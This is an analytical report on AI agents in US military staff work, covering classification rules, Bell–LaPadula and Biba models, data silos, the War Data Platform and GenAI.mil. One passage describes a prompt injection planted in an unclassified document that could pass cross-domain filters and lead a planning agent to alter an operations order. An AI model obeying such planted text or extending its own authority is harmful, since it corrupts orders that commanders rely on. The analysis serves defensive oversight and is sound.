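The Pentagon requires approval for each kind of data flow between networks. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), the owner of the information specifies the file types, the direction of transfer and the filtering. An authorizing official approves the device, and a Pentagon-wide risk committee, or a working group acting for it, separately decides whether the device may connect the two networks. Programs normally have to choose a device from an approved list. The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office has had national authority over these devices since a presidential memorandum of January 2022, according to slides by CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon information centre.

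These approvals suit regular, predictable transfers. The planning agent might decide halfway through a task that it needs a port's unclassified maintenance schedule, but it cannot open the schedule if nobody has approved that transfer.

#### What a filter can check

Filters work best on simple data. A weather message with fixed fields for wind and temperature is easy to check, but a long document has many places to hide data. The Australian guide warns that a cross-domain solution handling complex data is unlikely to eliminate leaks, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data.

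For transfers from a higher-classification network to a lower one, Department of Defense policy provides for "reliable human review", in which someone who knows the subject checks that the material meets the criteria for release. This review would limit an agent that produces text much faster than anyone can read it. However, the reviewer is checking for secrets, and could follow the policy correctly while releasing a bad plan.

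### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The theory behind these restrictions dates from the 1970s, when David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the non-profit MITRE Corporation studied how one computer could serve people with different clearances without leaking secrets. They set out their model in a series of reports for the US Air Force, beginning with *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), and consolidated it in 1976.

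The model has subjects, which are users or programs acting for them, and objects, such as files and databases. If L(s) is the subject's level and L(o) is the object's level, then:

- **Read rule:** the subject may read the object only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **Write rule:** the subject may write to the object only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The read rule matches the everyday idea of a clearance. The write rule protects against a program that someone with a clearance has wrongly trusted. Such a program could copy a SECRET file into an unclassified one, where anybody could open it. The write rule blocks the copy, whatever the program's instructions are. This is useful for AI agents because the protection does not depend on predicting how the agent will behave.

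A full security level also includes categories, such as the compartments that intelligence agencies use for particular sources. One level is at least as high as another only if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A reader with a TOP SECRET clearance therefore cannot read a report in a compartment they have no access to.

The rules have the following results for an agent with the level SECRET:

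| Object | Level | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather feed | Unclassified | Yes | No, because SECRET information could leak into it |
| Logistics database | SECRET | Yes | Yes |
| Operations order | SECRET | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence source report | TOP SECRET | No | Only by adding text blindly |

The last entry is allowed because text that moves upwards cannot reveal a secret to people with lower clearances. Bell and LaPadula distinguished this blind addition from ordinary editing, which requires the subject to read the object as well as write to it. Both rules apply to editing, so L(s) must equal L(o), which means the agent can edit only objects at its own level.

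If the TOP SECRET report warns that a bridge on the brigade's route is likely to come under attack, the agent will plan without that warning because of the read rule. Intelligence staff would have to write a SECRET version that leaves out the source, or an officer with the right clearance would have to notice the problem.

Bell and LaPadula also required that a table of permissions allow the access. The owner of the logistics database can therefore refuse the agent even though the database and the agent are both at SECRET. The owner can grant that permission, but nobody can waive the read and write rules for an ordinary program.

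### Where real networks depart from the model

Bell and LaPadula described one computer that holds information at several levels and checks each request. SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, has a multi-level mode that controls communication between parts of the computer that carry different labels. Separate networks are simpler and more common than these multi-level systems, which *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes as difficult and expensive to secure, partly because every piece of information needs a reliable label for as long as it exists.

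Network separation restricts reading more than the access-control model requires. The model allows an agent at SECRET to read any unclassified file, but on real networks an unclassified weather feed stays on NIPRNet until an approved channel copies it to SIPRNet. Writing upwards also requires an approved channel, because material from the low side could carry malicious code that damages the high side or opens a route for stealing data.

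Real practice is more permissive than the write rule, which prohibits an ordinary program from sending anything from SECRET to unclassified. A headquarters has to send some things down, such as a transport booking for a commercial carrier. Bell and LaPadula's model exempts "trusted" subjects from the write rule, and a cross-domain solution, with its filters and human reviewers, has much the same role.

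Networks can also be divided within a classification level. The Australian guide gives the example of a SECRET network with a restricted area for material that only Australian citizens may see. A joint task force with allied officers needs similar divisions, and an agent that serves the whole staff would have to respect all of them. A network can fail to enforce these divisions, as the first NGC2 prototype did by letting any authorised user open all the data.

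### The order is at the agent's own level

The operations order and the agent are both SECRET, so the secrecy rules allow the agent to change the order. If the agent halves the fuel allocation or schedules the brigade to move a day too early, it discloses nothing to anyone without clearance. Sending the changed order to subordinate units on SIPRNet doesn't break the rules either, if the recipients have clearance and a need to know.

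An agent can therefore move from summarising to sending without leaving SIPRNet. Classification does not stop it at any step in between, because a summary of the order and a new version of the order are equally secret. Once the agent is on the network, autonomy creep can continue as far as other permissions allow.

The read rule can also let in unreliable material. If somebody plants a prompt injection in an unclassified document and an approved channel carries the document up to SIPRNet, the agent may follow the instruction and alter the order. The cross-domain filter would probably stop a malicious program, but it could let through an instruction in ordinary English because that is valid text. A weather feed that contains only numbers in fixed fields would be much harder to use for this attack.

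### Biba's integrity rules

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this kind of danger in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He proposed giving subjects and objects integrity levels, which express how far people can rely on them. If I(s) and I(o) are the integrity levels of the subject and object, his strict policy reverses the Bell–LaPadula rules:

- **Read rule:** the subject may read the object only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
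- **Write rule:** the subject may write to the object only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

The write rule prevents a less reliable program from changing more reliable data. The read rule stops a program from reading unreliable data and passing on its errors.

A headquarters might give the agent medium integrity, the official order and the logistics database high integrity, and an outside weather feed low integrity. The agent could then read the order and the database but change neither. It could write its proposal in a separate medium-integrity draft, so it would remain on the drafting or recommending rung no matter how long it had been in service.

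The strict policy would also cause problems, because the agent could not read the weather feed even though the plan depends on the weather. Biba described a more flexible alternative, the low-water-mark policy, in which a subject may read anything but its integrity falls to the lowest level it has read. The agent could use the forecast, but could then write only to low-integrity objects.

The strict policy's read rule would also stop an officer with a high integrity level from reading the agent's medium-integrity draft, so the officer could not check it or copy it into the order. A usable system would need an exception for approved reviewers. The protection would then depend on how carefully they review, and a tired officer who approves everything would remove most of it.

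#### How much of this exists on military networks?

There is little public evidence that military networks apply Biba's rules to orders or supply records. They do have several weaker protections.

DISA rates IL5 and IL6 as high for integrity as well as confidentiality. That rating determines which security controls a cloud needs, but it does not rank the documents stored there by reliability. In the Australian guide, integrity means that nobody modifies information or systems without authorisation. An agent with write access has that authorisation, so its mistakes are not integrity violations under that definition.

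Cross-domain solutions come closer to Biba when they inspect what enters from the low side. But they work only at the boundary between networks, so they cannot help when the agent and the order are both on SIPRNet. Microsoft Windows has a mechanism, similar to Biba's write rule, that stops less trusted programs from changing more trusted parts of the computer. It protects the machine from bad software but does not check whether a fuel figure is right.

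The most important protection here is to keep the agent from changing the order, and ordinary file permissions can do this by giving its account read-only access. But an administrator can later grant write access by changing a setting, while under Biba's policy the agent would first need a higher integrity level. Permissions also don't depend on what the agent has just read, so an agent with write access keeps it after reading a document that an adversary has tampered with.

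Military networks enforce secrecy much more rigidly than integrity. Moving an agent from NIPRNet to SIPRNet requires a new installation and several approvals, but letting it rewrite an order it can already read may require only a new entry in a permissions table.

### Why output inherits the highest level

The Bell–LaPadula rules also limit where an agent can write its answers. If the agent reads object A and writes to object B, the read rule requires L(s) ≥ L(A) and the write rule requires L(B) ≥ L(s), so L(B) ≥ L(A). The agent can therefore write only to objects classified at least as highly as everything it has read.

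The rules for people are slightly different. Under Executive Order 13526, someone who summarises or restates classified information must carry its classification markings over to the new document, which is called derivative classification. The writer marks each part separately, and the whole document takes the highest level of any part. Someone who has read a SECRET order may still write an unclassified email about something else, because the email's level depends on what it contains.

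A language model makes it harder to separate SECRET information from unclassified information. The model may process a SECRET order and an unclassified supply table together, and nobody can reliably trace which of them influenced a particular sentence in its answer. The cautious solution is to treat every answer as SECRET until a person has reviewed it. Separation is harder still if the agent remembers earlier tasks, because it may include a detail from an earlier SECRET order in an unclassified request.

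This creates a trade-off over where to install the planning agent. On JWICS, it could read the TOP SECRET source report, along with copies of the order and supply data brought up through approved transfers. But its plan would start out as TOP SECRET, and staff would have to review it before it could go to the brigade on SIPRNet. On SIPRNet, the agent could change the order directly but could not read the source report. In this case, classification limits the authority of the better-informed agent by giving it less direct access to the order. An agent that needs only SECRET data does not face this limit.

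### When harmless records add up to a secret

An agent's output can also be more sensitive than anything it has read. Broadcom's Garrett Lee described a hypothetical readiness forecast whose conclusion appeared in none of the four data sets behind it. According to MeriTalk, Lee told a conference in Virginia on 6 November 2026 that organisations therefore have to protect what AI can infer as well as what they give it. The US government recognised this problem long before language models existed.

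Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Lee's readiness forecast could meet both conditions. A list of trucks under repair may be harmless by itself, but together with a deployment schedule it could show an adversary which brigade will be unable to move in March.

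Bell–LaPadula does not prevent this. If all four data sets are unclassified, its rules allow an unclassified agent to read each of them and write its answer to an unclassified file, even though the answer may belong on SIPRNet.

In practice, the problem matters most on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, are approved for IL5. If a logistics officer gave one of these models several supply and maintenance tables, it could produce a forecast that IL5 systems are not allowed to hold.

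Somebody would then have to recognise the forecast as a secret. Only officials with original classification authority can decide that new information needs classification. Other staff apply those decisions, often using written guides. Guides can cover combinations of information that their authors foresaw, but an agent can put together a new combination for every question. The officer who asked may have no reason to suspect a problem.

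If classified information ends up on an unclassified system, staff have to treat it as a spill and remove it. DISA requires encryption of stored data and does not allow one key to cover all or large parts of an organisation's data, so staff can destroy a key to make the affected data unreadable without losing everything else. Destroying the key would deal with a saved forecast, but staff would also have to find any copies in chat histories, activity logs or the agent's memory and treat them the same way.

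The data's owners could avoid some of this by moving the entire collection to a higher level in advance, but they would risk over-classifying it. They could also let the agent query only one or two of the tables, so that it never has enough data to make the inference. The J-5's planning agent, for example, might be allowed to check fuel for a single brigade but not to read the other brigades' readiness records.

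## How does divided ownership of data limit an agent?

A joint task force owns little of the data it plans with. Supply figures belong to the military services and logistics agencies, intelligence reports to the agencies that wrote them, and an ally's transport schedules to that ally. Each owner controls access to its own data. The J-5's planning agent could therefore have an ATO and run on SIPRNet but still have no data to work with.

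### Four causes of missing data

The simplest cause is that the data's owner refuses access. The agency that runs the ammunition database may refuse to give the planning agent an account because it worries about what the agent could infer from its tables, or because it prefers that its own analysts answer questions about ammunition. If the database is already on SIPRNet and has a working connection, the agency could reverse its decision in a day.

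Under originator control, the agency that produced a report decides who else the first recipients may share it with. Suppose the J-2 holds an intelligence agency's SECRET report on bridges along the brigade's route. The J-2's analysts can read it, but they need the agency's consent before they add it to the files the planning agent searches for the whole staff. The task force commander cannot give that consent. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report on the Pentagon's efforts to connect its command systems, found that intelligence agencies often do not provide their data to the wider military.

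Releasability markings determine which nationalities may see information. NOFORN means "not releasable to foreign nationals". If an Australian officer on the staff asks whether the brigade has enough fuel, the agent must answer without using a stock report marked NOFORN, although it could use that report to answer an American colleague. Officials told GAO about a SECRET database marked NOFORN that was critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia. Such markings can be hard to change, even if they were too strict from the start.

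Allies restrict their data too. Even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, the two cannot join the same data environment without an agreement with each other, according to combatant command officials. In that case, the planning agent could not combine their transport schedules in a plan that both countries could read. Little public evidence shows how often this affects operations. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated how Indo-Pacific Command shares intelligence with coalition partners, but the entire report is classified.

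Even when an owner is willing to share data, an agent may have no way to retrieve it. The brigade's fuel consumption rates might be in an old system that shows them on a screen but has no application programming interface (API), the means by which one program requests data from another. Other systems have an API, but a contractor owns its design, which can restrict the government's ability to connect more software. Staff get around this with what GAO calls "swivel chair" work, in which an analyst reads figures from several displays and types them into another system.

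The planning agent may receive the same empty result in all four cases. An officer who learns only that ammunition data is unavailable does not know whether to call the owner, an intelligence agency, an ally or a software engineer.

### The 2021 data decrees

The Pentagon has tried to weaken owners' control by declaring data a common resource. In the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a memo of 5 May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense issued five "data decrees":

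1. Share data as widely as possible, because all of it is a resource for the whole department.
2. List data in a shared catalogue, with specifications for connecting to it.
3. Provide automated interfaces that outside software can read, using industry standards and preferably open-source technology.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Protect data with good practice in authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring.

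The decrees on interfaces and storage would help an agent that cannot connect to an old fuel system. Treating all data as a common resource makes it harder for an owner to justify a refusal, although the owner can still cite the decree on security. The memo gave the Pentagon's chief data officer access to all of the department's data, but only let the officer help settle disputes between others. It could not bind allies or intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, so it did little about originator control and releasability.

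Public evidence on compliance is indirect because auditors have examined particular programs without checking each decree. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize" because of unfocused implementation. It still considered access to data the central obstacle. A year later, GAO found non-standard interfaces and separate data projects at eight of the 11 combatant commands. The Department of War's 2026 AI strategy requires officials to justify refusing data requests. It also orders the services to comply with the decrees and hand over their current catalogues, which suggests that the Pentagon's leaders did not think the 2021 memo had done enough.

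GAO also described a success much like the brigade example. Planners used to collect information separately from operational and logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slides to judge whether a course of action was feasible. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office connected two large data systems so that planners could see likely supply problems immediately and adjust the plan. Some combatant commands have since adopted the connection, so data owners and engineers can overcome these obstacles for a specific, valuable task.

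### Advana and the War Data Platform

With a shared data layer, the planning agent would not need a separate connection to every source. The Pentagon's main attempt at one was Advana, short for Advancing Analytics, which copies data from other systems into one repository and converts it into a common format. By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 systems, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026).

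That audit, published on 7 May 2026, focused on the 387 systems that do not handle finance. Advana's managers had connected 78 of them without first making a data-sharing agreement, which sets out each side's responsibilities. One of these, the Global Decision Support System, supplied data for almost three years before an agreement existed. Managers did not check that incoming data was complete and accurate, or tell owners when a transfer went wrong.

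The auditors warned that bad data could mislead leaders about logistics and readiness, but they found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data, so this was a risk more than a known harm. Advana's managers blamed staff shortages and said they had not thought the security standards applied to every source. They accepted two of the 12 recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*, they plan to use fewer agreements and keep them for cases with unusual requirements.

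For an AI agent, the missing agreements matter as much as the missing data. An owner can use an agreement to record who may use the data and for what. Without one, the data may reach the shared layer without the owner's restrictions, and the planning agent could then read a copy of a table whose owner would have refused it access.

Advana also lost many of its staff. In Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), an unnamed official described an 80% cut in contracted staff and turnover of close to 60%. In January 2026, the deputy secretary split the program into three parts, according to the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). The core became the War Data Platform, which is meant to give AI agents and other applications standardised access to data throughout the Pentagon. Of the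 other two parts, one supports financial audits and the other moves existing applications to the new platform.

The War Data Platform was still being built in late 2026. In July, the Department of War (2026) said the platform drew on more than 700 data sources and would have to integrate over 1,500. Accenture Federal Services won the integration work, worth up to $821 million over five years according to MeriTalk's *Accenture Lands $821M for War Data Platform Integration*. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported that people familiar with the deal expressed unease about how the government had handled it.

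The financial side appears to be further ahead. Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, reported that the platform receives regular feeds from 70 critical systems that account for most of the Pentagon's financial data. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, said modernising all the old systems within two years was not feasible, so his staff were copying the systems' data into the platform. The Department of War said the platform's financial controls passed an independent examination covering the period to 30 June 2026. That result does not resolve the inspector general's criticisms, which concerned non-financial data such as logistics and readiness. The examination covered an IL5 environment, so the planning agent on SIPRNet would still need an approved transfer or a SECRET copy of the data.

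Other parts of the military are building their own shared layers, including the Army with NGC2. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems. An agent may soon face fewer but larger silos, and a planning task that needs both Army and Air Force data may still cross a boundary between them.

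### The dispute over NIPRGPT

One military service can keep its data out of another's AI system even after that system has received approval, as the Army did with an Air Force system in 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. People throughout the Pentagon used it, and the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms that it had an authority to operate (ATO). The Army blocked NIPRGPT on Army networks on 17 April 2025.

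Gabriele Chiulli, who later wrote the critical memo about NGC2, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. An Army survey had shown that soldiers were using experimental chatbots in ways that could put Army data at risk. Chiulli found NIPRGPT's instructions confusing and worried that the Air Force might issue guidance on Army data that contradicted the Army's own. He also wanted the Army to keep records of chatbot use to answer public information requests.

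Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, was not comfortable that NIPRGPT and other early tools were secure enough for personal information and sensitive contract data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025).

Chiulli also said cost was the biggest factor apart from security, because NIPRGPT was free to users and the Army did not know how long the Air Force would pay for it. Weeks after the block, the Army introduced its own chatbot workspace, run on a commercial platform that tracks which users may see which data. Some of the dispute may therefore have been ordinary competition between services. But the Army's replacement also let soldiers use language models with Army data under Army rules, which fits the reasons Chiulli and Garciga gave.

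Pentagon policy encourages the services to accept each other's authorizations to operate (ATOs), but it allowed the Army to reject the Air Force's. A former Air Force adviser called such a ban "a little bit out of the ordinary", while John Weiler, a long-time campaigner for procurement reform, called it unprecedented.

The services never publicly settled who should set the rules when one service's data enters another's model. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT before the Air Force closed it in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force had not provided a tool for exporting users' data and that its memo did not make clear what would happen to that data after the closure. A planning agent that stores drafts and notes for a joint staff would raise the same problem, because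 its files would mix data from several owners.

### Good data and clear judgment

Economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a broader reason to expect such disputes. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes statistical prediction cheaper, which increases the value of the good data and clear judgment it depends on. Georgia Tech's summary of the article divides a decision into data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgment about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action itself. A company that predicts demand for a product may have years of reliable sales records and a clear goal, while a headquarters at war often has neither reliable data nor agreement about what matters most.

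They expect military organisations that adopt AI to become more complex, because someone has to manage the data and make the judgments, and they expect adversaries to try to corrupt both the data and the judgments. There are signs of this added complexity in the Army, which set up a data operations centre in April 2026 as a six-month pilot and has since extended it by a year (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). The missing checks on Advana's incoming data show why attempts to corrupt data are plausible, although the inspector general's published findings do not describe an attack.

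A data silo can either stop the planning agent from making a recommendation or let it make one from incomplete data. To illustrate the second case, suppose the brigade needs 300,000 litres of fuel and the agent finds 350,000 litres in the depot. An air wing has already reserved 120,000 of those litres, but the reservation is recorded in an Air Force system that the agent cannot read. The agent therefore reports a surplus of 50,000 litres when the brigade is actually 70,000 litres short.

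Here the silo made the agent's recommendation worse, but the recommendation carries the same authority. If the silo had hidden a second fuel depot instead, the agent would have been too cautious. The agent stops for a missing source only if its developers have made that source compulsory, for example by preventing the agent from ranking courses of action until it has checked the Air Force's reservations.

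An experienced logistics officer might remember the air wing and call its staff. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people become more important as militaries rely more on AI. But Goldfarb and Lindsay are describing what good decisions require, which a headquarters may not provide. An officer with ten minutes to approve a plan may accept the surplus without calling anyone.

Their argument also predates current AI agents. An agent that compares courses of action may weigh speed against fuel use or risk to troops, and such weighing is part of what they call judgment. If the commander has not specified those priorities, the agent will rank the options using assumptions that nobody on the staff chose. Better access to data would correct the fuel figure but would not settle whether the brigade should move quickly or conserve fuel.

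### Read-only feeds and the last human step

Shared data layers often begin with read-only feeds. A supply system regularly sends a copy of its records to the platform, and the planning agent reads the copy. If the agent concludes that the brigade needs another 70,000 litres of fuel, it can recommend a transfer, but a supply officer has to enter the request in the original system because changes to the copy don't affect it.

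An officer who enters the agent's request by hand has a chance to notice that it is wrong. This is a weak check if the officer just copies the agent's figures, and retyping can add errors. The agent still cannot complete the transaction alone, even if its plan is good and the staff trust it.

Two-way data sharing can remove this step. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the War Data Platform team was activating "bi-directional data sharing" for important logistics and personnel data. His examples were GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which manages patient movement. He did not say that AI agents would write to these systems, and two-way sharing can still include human approval. To enter a fuel request directly, an agent would need an interface that accepts changes, an account with write access, and rules that let the request through without an officer's approval.

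A two-way connection also makes faulty data transfers more serious, because an agent with write access could copy the errors back into the system of record. The inspector general found that Advana lacked validation checks and error notices. With a two-way connection, these would protect the supply system as well as the people reading Advana's copy of the data.

Engineers have good reasons to build these connections, which save staff from retyping and keep records up to date. The Army's chief data and analytics officer has said that the speed of adoption depends less on the best algorithm than on how easily staff can integrate agents into their work (GovCIO Media & Research, *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*). But if an officer takes part in a fuel order only because two systems cannot exchange data, there may be no rule requiring that step. Connecting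 the systems can then remove the step without anyone deciding that the agent should order fuel by itself.

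## What do AI agents do in headquarters today?

Most AI agents that US military staff use today write drafts from unclassified material, and a person decides what to do with the drafts. A few larger systems work with the intelligence and operational data that commanders use to plan.

### The main systems

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets users without programming skills build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. The agents can work through several steps, use various data sources and serve a whole team, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives examples such as drafting award submissions and breaking a project into a checklist. Some of the work is closer to operations. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers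 vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require.

The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, analyses military data and helps staff find targets. It runs on classified networks. Breaking Defense reported in May 2026 that the system already used Anthropic's language model Claude on those networks.

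Thunderforge is a planning project that involves the contractor Scale AI. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's own blog, describes agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. The post is about a design and gives no results from its use.

The Pentagon wants the Agent Network to scan intelligence feeds and operational networks continuously and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One (2026). The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners in the project. MeriTalk reported that the first uses would include predictive targeting, and that units would share agents on a common network so that each did not have to build its own.

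DefenseScoop reported on 5 August 2026 that another supplier, the business software company Salesforce, planned to deliver newly authorised AI agents across the Pentagon.

In the table, "unknown" means that the sources in that row leave the point open.

| System | Network | What it reads | What it can write | Human step that remains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil with Agent Designer | Unclassified, up to IL5 | Documents, images and financial data | Drafts, memos and checklists; access to systems of record unknown | The user should review a draft before submitting it | Breaking Defense, Kelly, Department of War |
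| Maven Smart System | Classified; exact levels unknown | Imagery and other military data; full range unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Breaking Defense, Kane and Chaudhry |
| Thunderforge | Unknown | Unknown | Simulation results and tested courses of action, as planned | The commander decides | Tadross and Jonker |
| Agent Network | Unknown | Intelligence and operational systems | Options and recommended courses of action; other write access unknown | The commander decides | Defense One, MeriTalk |
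| Salesforce's agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | DefenseScoop |

### How many agents are there?

Published counts of the agents built on GenAI.mil seem inconsistent. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that staff had built over 103,000 by mid-April. Later that month, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, put the number at 100,000, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* claimed "hundreds of thousands" on 1 May, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) repeated this on 23 June. A week later, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said there were more than 100,000, as Edwards reported. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored and which apparently dates from November, puts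 the total at more than half a million, including over 40,000 from the first week.

Some of the difference comes from wording. "More than 100,000" is a minimum, so it would still be true at 300,000. Officials also sometimes refer to agents that staff have built, sometimes to agents that staff have deployed, and sometimes to agents that the platform supports. It is unclear whether the totals include agents that people tried once and abandoned.

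After the first week, staff built about 63,000 agents in four weeks, or about 16,000 a week. At that rate there would have been about 140,000 agents on 1 May, 275,000 at the end of June and 555,000 in early November. The half-million figure is therefore plausible, and Stanley's figure was probably out of date when he gave it. "Hundreds of thousands" looks like an exaggeration for 1 May, unless staff started building much faster in late April.

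These counts appear to include anything a user has created with Agent Designer. One agent might search and compare several document collections, while another might be little more than saved instructions for writing award submissions in the right format.

The number of sessions is a better guide to how much staff use the agents. A session is one person using one agent once. By mid-April there had been 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent, and the total was growing by about 180,000 a week. The platform had around 1.2 million users, so even if every session in a given week came from a different person, only about 15% of users used an agent that week. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, so many of the others may get hardly any use.

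Staff built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks, and it would be difficult to check each one. The unnamed official pointed to the platform's IL5 authorization, which covers security but not the quality of an agent's drafts. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, credited a test team with evaluating the safety and reliability of work that uses AI. Such a team can look closely at only a small fraction of that many agents.

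### The official who could not build agents

In September 2026 an unnamed US official described a much more limited platform, saying that GenAI.mil offered no API access, did not work inside their inbox and gave them no way to build agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official pays for Claude privately and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems.

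The complaint about building agents, taken literally, conflicts with other evidence. The Pentagon had opened Agent Designer to all three million of its personnel in March, and the photograph at the top of Vincent's article shows a GenAI.mil team in Hawaii teaching sailors to build agents in July.

The official may have worked in an office without access to Agent Designer, or may have tried only the newer models on the platform. ChatGPT Mil, which had arrived less than two weeks earlier, initially offered chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot set up for a particular purpose). According to Vincent, other features were to follow.

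More likely, the official meant a different kind of agent. An agent on a home computer can open a mailbox, work through the messages and act on them. To do this, it needs a connection to the mailbox and often an API that lets other software call the model. The official said both were missing. If Agent Designer's agents lack them too, none of the half a million agents staff have built may be able to answer an email.

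The Pentagon's list of AI projects supports this explanation. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) describes the seven priority projects that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to AI models, while putting agents into office workflows is a separate project called Enterprise Agents.

It is unclear whether the complaint still holds. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said on 20 October that GenAI.mil was designed to bring AI models to existing data and help users search repositories they could not use effectively before, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Better access to repositories would help an agent read more but would not let it send a message or change a record.

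Suppose the J-5's officer asks an agent on GenAI.mil to request unclassified berth times from a port. Without a link to the inbox, the agent can only write the message, and the officer has to copy it into an email and send it. A new connection could remove this manual step, as it could for a fuel request that an officer has to retype.

### What the May agreements brought to classified networks

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks because most users were there. Classified and top secret networks would come later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

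The May agreements for classified networks covered SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some develop language models, while others mainly provide computing infrastructure. According to Breaking Defense, some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details.

The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that it was also unclear how the military would use them. Mapes told the news outlet that the Pentagon wanted to extend GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7, and that he expected additional models within a few months. The two models added to GenAI.mil in August, ChatGPT and Grok, were approved for IL5.

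Both models had also reached Maven by September. Michael said that Maven's users, who had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok faster than either. Michael oversaw the change and was in a public dispute with Anthropic, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality. But it indicates that products from at least two of the eight companies were in use on classified networks.

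It is less clear where the other companies stand. In early July Edwards, citing Defense One, wrote that GenAI.mil already hosted products from seven of them at IL6 and IL7. In the same article, Stanley says the Pentagon was still "looking at" moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. Both could be true if the products ran on classified networks under separate arrangements and GenAI.mil was not yet available there. In that case, an officer on SIPRNet might be able to use a language model but not the tool that colleagues on NIPRNet use to build agents.

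### Claims of time saved

The largest claimed time saving comes from an agent that specialists built alongside its users. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said the agent had cut a cyber workflow in the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. His team built it at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and asked the cyber officers involved to help spread its use. According to MeriTalk, Hetrick also said that another agent had cut a reporting process for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

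Hetrick was promoting his own team's work, and MeriTalk's report leaves out which steps the cyber agent took over and which network it ran on. It is also unclear whether the 15 hours include the time people spend checking the agent's output, or whether anyone compared the quality of the results.

Hetrick's team works with GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform, so it has several ways to give an agent the data it needs. The official who preferred to work at home had neither specialist help nor an API. The contrast suggests access matters a great deal, though the official was also comparing different models.

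Glassman said he told a team that had lost staff to do the best they could with GenAI.mil on a report they had to produce for Congress. About a week later, he said, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot judge it.

The circumstances of that story also affect human control. Glassman said that pressure on the workforce from staff departures and the war with Iran had pushed people to use AI. Another official told Vincent that their team must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to them. In such an office, a drafting agent gains no authority, but staff can no longer choose to work without AI, and fewer people may be available to check the drafts.

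### An action officer's view

Canter's *Automating the Action Officer* helps explain why faster drafting may not improve a headquarters' work. An action officer is a staff member who prepares papers, coordinates with other offices and follows up on decisions. Canter describes a task he once received, a plan to merge operational and intelligence reports in a new tool for decision-makers.

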